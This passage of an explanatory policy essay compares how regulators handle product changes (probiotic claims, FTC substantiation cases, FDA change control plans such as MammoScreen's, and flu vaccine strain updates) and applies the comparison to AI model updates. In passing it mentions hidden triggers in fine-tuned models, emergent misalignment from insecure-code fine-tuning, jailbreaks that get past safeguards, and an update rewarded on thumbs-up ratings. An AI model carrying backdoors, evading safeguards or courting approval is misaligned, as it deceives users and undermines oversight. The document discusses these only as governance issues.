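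The record isn't enough by itself, though. Even if 100 randomly chosen strains of a species all proved harmless, up to about 3% of its strains could still be harmful, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for failure rates. The other reason is that companies can look directly for many of the known dangers, because resistance and toxin genes have recognisable sequences. There is no similar list of genes to check for a claimed benefit such as "reduces bloating".

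Regulators can sometimes presume benefits for a group too. The EU allows a claim that live yoghurt cultures improve lactose digestion if the yoghurt contains at least 100 million live cells per gram. The claim covers two species and doesn't specify a strain, because the bacteria used to make yoghurt have an enzyme that breaks down lactose. Presuming a benefit for a whole group depends on having good reason to think that every member shares the cause of the effect.

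The presumption of safety can fail in several ways:

- **The species is too mixed.** Some strains of *Enterococcus faecium* help to make cheese and others cause serious infections in hospitals, so EFSA has kept the species off its list.
- **The strain has a disqualifying trait,** such as an acquired resistance gene.
- **The consumers are more vulnerable.** A good record in healthy adults says little about premature babies. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors about probiotics for this group after a baby died.
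- **The use is different.** EFFCA (2026), an industry body for food cultures, says a history of safe use can support the safety of traditional mixtures of strains. This is reasonable for a cheese culture that people keep using in cheese, but weaker for the same culture at a high dose in a capsule.

The same gene can also be a risk in one product and not in another. EFSA (2026) treats a resistance gene as a risk if consumers will swallow the live bacterium. If the bacterium only produces an ingredient, and tests find no living cells or DNA in the final product, EFSA doesn't treat the gene as a risk. In the notation used for AI models, *w* is the same in both cases and *c* determines whether anyone is exposed to the hazard.

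Safety claims about a bacterial strain are easier to extend to a related strain than claims of benefit are. The reverse is usually true for fine-tuned AI models. A new fine-tuned model doesn't belong to a group with a long record of use, and developers can't yet search its parameters for a hidden trigger phrase as reliably as a laboratory can search a genome for a known resistance gene.

### Health Canada's claims for whole species

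Health Canada allows more health claims at species level than EFSA does. Its guidance on probiotics in food lists eligible species, including *Lactobacillus rhamnosus* and *Bifidobacterium longum*. If a food has at least a billion live cells of these species per serving, a company can label it with a statement such as "probiotic that contributes to healthy gut flora" without a trial of its own strain.

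More specific claims need evidence for the strain. Health Canada's standard document of accepted claims for supplements lets companies say that LGG can help reduce the risk of diarrhoea caused by antibiotics. They can't make that claim for another strain of *L. rhamnosus* just because it belongs to the same species.

| Claim | Level at which the regulator accepts it | What a company still has to show |
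|---|---|---|
| EFSA: presumed safe | Species | The strain belongs to the species and has no disqualifying traits |
| EFSA: improves lactose digestion | The two yoghurt species | Enough live cells |
| EFSA: other probiotic benefits | Strain or defined mixture | Human evidence for the effect |
| Health Canada: contributes to healthy gut flora | Listed species | The right species and enough live cells |
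| Health Canada: reduces a particular kind of diarrhoea | Strain | A match with an accepted strain and its conditions, or new evidence |

The Canadian species-level claim is safe to generalise largely because it is so weak. It could describe nearly any live member of a common gut species. Shoppers may read "healthy gut flora" as a promise that they will feel better, which would need much stronger evidence. The European Commission avoids this misreading by treating even the word "probiotic" as a health claim.

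### The FTC's test of fit

Advertisers must hold adequate evidence, known as substantiation, before they run an advertisement. The FTC doesn't approve health claims in advance, but it can take action against advertisers who lack this evidence. For health products, the evidence must be "competent and reliable scientific evidence", judged by the standards of experts in the field.

The 2022 guidance warns that advertisers often have valid studies that don't support their claims. It tells them to compare the study's dose, formulation, ingredients and method of use with the product's, and to consider who took part and what the researchers measured. If the differences are significant, the advertiser has to work out whether the results still apply. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it draws on more than 200 cases since 1998.

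In one example, a company wants to cite two independent, well-controlled trials in Japan for its probiotic drink. The trials found that a probiotic reduced the symptoms of Crohn's disease, but they used a different strain, in a time-release capsule, on people whose diet may differ a lot from that of Americans. Any of these differences could affect the result. The FTC's staff don't rule out using the trials, but the company has to consider whether the findings would carry over to its drink.

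Dose can matter just as much. The guidance cites a settlement with NBTY, a supplement company, over claims that 100 milligrams of DHA, an omega-3 fat, promotes healthy brain and eye development in children. NBTY's product contained 100 micrograms, a thousandth of that amount. In an older case, a company cited research on the anti-cancer benefits of vegetables to sell tablets that contained the equivalent of one-sixteenth of a serving.

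A study of a similar product can still count. In another of the guidance's examples, a company has a good 12-week trial of its own joint supplement, along with several large European trials of a similar formulation and dose. An independent expert checks the European research and finds the total evidence sufficient, and the staff conclude that the claim is probably substantiated. In this case, though, the European trials add to direct evidence from the company's own product.

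### Two supplement cases with different results

In 2008 a federal court in Georgia ruled against National Urological Group and several others over two weight-loss products, Thermalean and Lipodrene, and a sexual-dysfunction product, Spontane-ES. Advertisements for Lipodrene promised that users could lose up to 42% of their body fat and 19% of their weight, and called the product clinically proven. The sellers admitted they had never tested any of the three products. They relied on studies of the ingredients.

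The FTC's experts testified that claims about a whole product required a clinical trial of that product or an exact duplicate. One added that a study with higher doses or a different combination of active ingredients wouldn't be enough. The sellers offered no expert to dispute this, so the court adopted the standard and found the claims unsubstantiated. It held the sellers liable for more than $15.8 million, according to Nutritional Outlook.

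The sellers argued that their claims were only about the ingredients. Claims that narrow would have been easier to defend, but the advertisements made promises about the products. Referring only to an ingredient may not be enough either. Under the FTC's guidance, advertising a sports drink's "clinically tested ingredient" implies that the drink itself works, and experts may require a test of the drink.

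In *United States of America v. Bayer Corporation*, Linares (2015), a federal judge in New Jersey, reached a very different result. Bayer sold Phillips' Colon Health, a probiotic with three named strains, to defend against occasional constipation, diarrhoea, gas and bloating. Under a 2007 settlement, it had to have competent and reliable evidence for such claims. The government asked the judge to hold the company in contempt.

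Bayer had given the FTC nearly 100 studies, mostly on the same species rather than the same strains. One had tested a different strain of *Bifidobacterium bifidum* on people with irritable bowel syndrome. Bayer's supplier had also run two strain-level studies. The first was positive on its main outcome. The second, with just over 100 people, was mostly neutral and probably too small to detect a benefit.

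The government's expert, Loren Laine, said that only a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of the exact product in the target population would be sufficient evidence. Bayer's probiotics expert, Daniel Merenstein, replied that the species-level trials were sufficient by themselves. Linares sided with Bayer. He gave weight to Laine's admission that he wasn't an expert in probiotics and knew of no supplement that had been through such a trial.

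This doesn't show that species-level evidence is good enough in general. The government had to prove contempt by clear and convincing evidence, under a settlement that didn't mention randomised trials. The FTC's guidance at the time also let companies use tests of a "similar formulation". No supplement had met Laine's standard, which shows that the industry's evidence was thin as well as that his standard was unusual. Bayer's claims were mild, rather like the ones Health Canada allows for whole species. A claim to treat Crohn's disease would have been much harder to defend with the same evidence.

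In the 2022 guidance, FTC staff say that health claims will generally need randomised trials, and they treat the Bayer decision as having been decided on a narrow question. In *Misguided*, the law firm Kelley Drye objects that the 1998 guidance set no fixed formula and allowed all kinds of evidence to be considered. This is a fair criticism of the stricter position on study type. The requirement that studies fit the product changed much less, since the 1998 guidance already discussed when companies could extrapolate from studies done under different conditions.

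### FTC orders on AI accuracy claims

The FTC has used the same idea of substantiation against companies that sell AI software, including IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, and Workado, which sells a tool that is supposed to detect AI-written text. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
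| IntelliVision | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the top 100 algorithms tested by NIST, the US standards agency, as of December 2023 |
| IntelliVision | No gender or racial bias | No adequate evidence |
| IntelliVision | Trained on millions of faces | Images of about 100,000 people, plus computer-made variants of them |
| IntelliVision | Photos and videos can't fool it | No adequate evidence |
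| Workado | 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text | About 53% accurate on non-academic text |

The NIST comparison comes from Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, which dates the final IntelliVision order to January 8, 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent evidence. The training data claim counted pictures instead of people. A million altered pictures of 100,000 people don't have the variety of a million people, and a buyer worried about racial bias would care about that variety.

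Workado's detector was built for a different kind of text from what its customers submitted. The company said it had trained the detector on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, but according to the FTC's complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, the model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado hadn't created, trained or fine-tuned the model, and hadn't tested its accuracy on the marketing copy and other plain text that customers usually submit.

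An FTC official said Workado's AI-text detector "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is fair depends on what the detector's 53% score measures. The FTC's announcement gives it as accuracy on general-purpose content, but the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) gives it as accuracy on AI-generated text. If the test used only AI-generated text, a detector that called everything AI-written would have scored 100%. Testing whether GPT-4 can identify primes using only prime numbers has the same problem.

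We would then need to know how often the detector flagged human writing. If it caught 53% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text, about 98% of the texts it flagged in an equal mix of the two would be AI-written, which is much better than a coin toss. It would still miss nearly half of the AI text, so Workado's claim of 98% accuracy across all types of text would be false either way.

Both cases were about missing evidence and test conditions. Neither involved a company testing one version of its software and selling another, so they don't establish that the FTC would treat an untested update as deceptive. Its general rule would presumably apply, though, if an advertiser used an old version's score to sell a new one.

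The Workado order requires the company's evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness" to support its claims, which could matter for model updates. Workado had advertised its detector's accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4, and the first two names cover many models. An unchanged detector could therefore become less accurate as the models behind those names changed. The order, which normally lasts 20 years, also requires Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, so customers should be able to see whether it tested the detector on text from current models.

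## Medical devices and flu vaccines with changes approved in advance

The FTC judges an advertiser's evidence once the product is on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, so it needs a rule for changes the maker introduces afterwards. For some AI devices, it now approves a set of future changes along with the device. For decades, it has also let flu vaccine makers replace their vaccines' active ingredients every year without a new efficacy trial.

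### The ordinary rule for software changes

Most medium-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. For other changes, the maker only has to keep a record, which FDA inspectors can ask to see.

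FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) contains a flowchart for applying this rule. The flowchart shows the outcomes the agency considers likely, which aren't binding.

| Question about the change | If yes |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Keep a record |
| Does it only bring the software back to its cleared specification? | Keep a record |
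| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't already control? | New 510(k) |
| Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? | New 510(k) |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) |

If every answer is no, a record is usually enough.

One of the FDA's examples is a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree by too much. The maker widens the tolerance to prevent unnecessary stops and concludes from its own analysis that the new setting is safe. The maker still needs a new 510(k) because the change alters a safeguard against serious harm.

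In another pair of examples, a laboratory analyser wrongly merges old and new records. If the cause is a coding mistake, the repair only brings the analyser back to its specification, and the maker keeps a record. If the specification was badly worded and has to change, the maker must work through the remaining questions. Much the same bug is therefore handled differently depending on what the maker had specified beforehand.

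A change meant to significantly improve clinical results will probably need a new 510(k), because improvements count as well as setbacks. Passing routine tests doesn't remove the requirement if the change *could* have had a significant effect. The maker also has to compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, so the comparison includes all the small changes made since then.

The rule is awkward for machine learning because companies usually retrain a model to improve it. By the consultancy Innolitics' count in its *2025 Year in Review*, the median AI device cleared in 2025 waited 142 days. At that pace, a company that retrained its model every quarter would have the next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

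### What a change control plan contains

In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency issued the current edition in August 2025, and it has the same three parts, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

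The description of modifications lists a few specific changes, each of which the maker can test. It also covers how often the changes will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every copy of the device will get the same update. The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance. The test data must be new to the model and should generally come from different sites than the training data. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls the risks.

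The FDA considers that three kinds of change may be suitable for approval in advance: retraining on more data of the same type, accepting new inputs such as images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of its original patients.

A plan can't give a device a new intended use. The FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients a device is for) to fall outside a plan, because they would be "difficult for FDA to assess prospectively". The ordinary rule applies to any change that isn't on the list. It also applies to a listed change that misses its pass mark or departs from the protocol, and such a change will probably need a new submission. A maker that goes ahead without one risks seizure of the device or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally needs a new submission too.

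As a safeguard against drift, a maker that seeks clearance for a later device by comparing it with this one must use the version from before any changes under the plan. It can use the modified version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

FDA recommends a label for users stating that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. As changes take effect, the maker should add what it changed and how, the data it used, the device's current performance, and how users will learn of updates, such as through a version history. OpenAI's one-sentence note on GPT-5.3 Instant would fall well short of these recommendations. They are not binding, but FDA can require any labelling that users need to operate a changing device safely.

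Few makers have used the option so far. Innolitics counted authorised plans in 30 of the 295 AI clearances in 2025. Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues found similarly low use and called it a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### The plan for MammoScreen 4

MammoScreen, made by the French company Therapixel, marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores them from one to ten. The doctor makes the final decision. The FDA (2025) cleared version 4 on July 3, 2025, with a plan that allows two changes:

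1. Therapixel can add support for GE's mammography machines without retraining the software.
2. It can add support for one further manufacturer, besides Hologic and GE, with retraining. This change can also include GE if the first one fails.

The pass marks are based on AUC, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer a higher score than one without. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For each combination of images, Therapixel compares the AUC on the new manufacturer's mammograms with the AUC on Hologic's. In this non-inferiority test, the lower limit of the 95% interval for the difference must stay above a set margin.

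| Images | AUC on Hologic (95% interval) | Largest loss the interval may include |
|---|---|---|
| 2D only | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.02 |
| 3D and 2D | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.02 |
| 3D and synthetic 2D | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.02 |
| 3D and 2D, with an earlier 2D exam | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) | 0.02 |
| 3D and synthetic 2D, with an earlier exam of the same type | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) | 0.05 |

These figures are for whole mammograms. Therapixel must also pass for each breast and each finding.

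Suppose the AUC on GE's 2D images is 0.005 lower than on Hologic's. With an interval of ±0.025, the lower bound is −0.030, and GE support fails. Narrowing the interval to ±0.015 would raise the lower bound to −0.020, so GE support would just pass, but this would require about 2.8 times as many mammograms.

The margin in the last row is more than twice as wide as the others. This is hard to justify on medical grounds, because a missed cancer is no less serious for those patients. Therapixel presumably chose the wider margin because data were scarce, since that combination has the least precise reference score.

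AUC also depends only on how the software ranks mammograms. If every GE mammogram scored one point higher than an equivalent Hologic one, the AUC on GE images would be the same (ignoring the cap at ten), but doctors would see more alarming scores. The published summary lists no other primary measure, though the full plan may include further checks.

Therapixel has to email users at least two weeks before an update, and users can opt out during that time. A clinic can therefore keep the version it has tested, but two clinics using "MammoScreen 4" may have different software.

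Several plausible changes would have needed a new submission:

- retraining the software just to make it more accurate on Hologic images, which isn't on the list
- supporting a new manufacturer whose images missed a pass mark
- loosening a margin after seeing the results
- letting the software dismiss normal mammograms without a doctor, which would be a new intended use

The next version, MammoScreen 5, did go through a new submission. Therapixel hadn't changed the algorithm, but the new version accepts extra views and new combinations of current and earlier images. In the notation used for AI models, *w* stayed the same and *c* changed. The FDA (2026) received the submission on March 5, 2026 and cleared it 16 weeks later. Therapixel tested the software on images from 9,789 patients but ran no new clinical study. It relied on its studies of doctors using MammoScreen 3, which are reasonable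 bridging evidence if the new combinations give the doctor equally accurate marks.

The public summary isn't good enough to check this. Therapixel gives its pass mark as a positive lower limit for the difference in AUC (FDA, 2026), but it counts a difference of −0.004 (interval −0.011 to +0.002) as a success. It presumably set a small negative margin and left it out of the summary. The summary also has identical results under identical column labels for two different combinations of images, which is probably a copying error. MammoScreen 5 supports GE machines, but Therapixel doesn't say in the summary whether it added them under the plan.

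### Flu vaccines

Flu viruses change so quickly that last year's vaccine may protect poorly this year. The World Health Organization recommends strains for new vaccines twice a year, in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one. The FDA chooses the strains for the United States, and each manufacturer applies to amend its existing licence. Manufacturers don't have time for a new efficacy trial, because production takes about six months and a trial would have to run through a flu season. By the end of that season, the vaccine might be out of date.

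The arrangement works because nearly everything else stays the same. A maker uses the same production method, which for most vaccines means growing the virus in hens' eggs, then killing and purifying it. The dose is also fixed, with a standard shot containing 15 micrograms of haemagglutinin per strain. Haemagglutinin is the surface protein that most protective antibodies attack.

Before the strains are chosen, laboratories check whether antibodies raised against a candidate virus recognise the viruses in circulation. The maker then measures the amount of haemagglutinin in each batch using reference materials from regulators, and tests for sterility and surviving virus. The evidence linking these measurements to protection is older, and includes the trials behind the original licence and studies relating antibody levels to infection.

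European regulators used to require a small trial of each year's vaccine, with about 50 younger adults and 50 older ones, but dropped the requirement about a decade ago in favour of closer safety monitoring. Such small trials couldn't reveal much, because by the 3/*n* rule, a side effect that appears in none of 50 people could still affect up to 6% of that age group.

The assumption that a new strain will behave like the old one has failed in several ways:

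- **The virus moved on.** The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination cut the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 60% in 2010–11 but only 19% in 2014–15. Most of the H3N2 viruses that winter had drifted away from the strain in the vaccine.
- **The process changed the strain.** Viruses can mutate as they adapt to eggs. Canadian researchers linked poor protection in 2012–13 to mutations of this kind in the H3N2 vaccine strain.
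- **The new strain didn't suit the product.** FluMist, a nasal spray, contains weakened live virus that has to multiply in the nose. It gave children little protection against H1N1 in some seasons after 2009, and US advisers stopped recommending it for two winters. The maker found that its H1N1 strain had been multiplying poorly and replaced it.
- **The new strain caused harm.** In 2010 an Australian seasonal vaccine made by CSL caused fever-related seizures in young children far more often than expected. Investigators traced the problem to the way the new strains interacted with CSL's manufacturing process.

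In the CSL case, an established process and a routine strain change together caused an effect that the usual batch tests weren't designed to detect.

In the United States, a flu vaccine's package carries the season, such as "2025–2026 Formula", and its label lists the strains, so a doctor can tell which version a patient received. Most doses expire around the end of June, so an old version can't stay in use under the same name.

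### Could either arrangement suit general-purpose AI?

Change control plans would suit many products built *on* general-purpose models. For example, a company that sells a tool for drafting radiology reports could list "switch to the provider's next fixed version" as a permitted change, with pass marks for omissions and invented findings. The company would have to avoid aliases, because the FDA expects makers to know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain. Language models are already entering this system. IntuitionLabs' *Predetermined change control plan* describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as the first software device with a language model that patients use directly.

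The models themselves are a much worse fit. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the FDA's approval system for the most advanced models would work badly, partly because it is hard to define the product being regulated. A change control plan makes that even harder. The FDA can approve future versions of MammoScreen because it knows they will read mammograms, and it is reluctant to approve even new indications in advance. A general-purpose model has no intended use to hold constant, and customers find new uses for it without any update.

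A higher AUC than planned doesn't harm patients, so Therapixel's pass marks for MammoScreen only have to rule out a decline. But if a general-purpose model gets better at biology, the safety argument that justified its release may no longer hold. A plan for such a model would need upper limits on dangerous capabilities as well as lower limits on refusals.

The hardest problem is side effects. The flu arrangement depends on a fixed process giving a similar product when the content changes. Emergent misalignment is a counterexample, since Betley's team got a misaligned GPT-4o just by replacing secure code with insecure code in the same fine-tuning process. A developer therefore can't infer that an update is safe just because it was trained with the usual recipe.

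Flu vaccines sometimes go wrong too, but regulators accept the risk because an outdated vaccine fails to protect people. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose when to update, and the old model usually works as well as it did the day before. The closest equivalent to a new flu strain is a new jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards. Delay does harm in that case, so a fast route approved in advance would make sense, particularly for changes to a separate filter, which don't alter the model's parameters.

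A plan might also cover small rounds of post-training. Suppose a developer wanted approval in advance for monthly updates to tone and formatting. The plan could set these conditions:

- The developer compares every update with the last fully assessed version.
- Helpful-only versions score at most two points higher on dangerous biology questions, at the upper limit of the 95% interval.
- The rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks rises by less than half a point, by the same standard.
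- The update adds no new tools and no new source of reward in training.
- Any failure leads to a full assessment.

The third condition alone could take thousands of prompts per version, which is affordable for a large developer.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful test of such a plan. Its biology and jailbreak scores probably changed little, in which case it would have met the first three conditions. Only the ban on new reward sources would have stopped it, because the update added users' thumbs-up ratings as a reward, and that condition is much easier to think of in hindsight. A plan limited to numerical tests would probably have let the update through. The expert testers' unease was a better warning than the scores, so a plan should let such testers halt an update even if they can't say what is wrong with it.

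An outside reviewer also has to be able to reject a weak plan. The FDA reviews MammoScreen's pass marks before Therapixel can use them. The EU's exemption for planned changes to high-risk systems and California's rule on modified models often involve no outside review, so a company could write a plan with margins wide enough for any update to pass.
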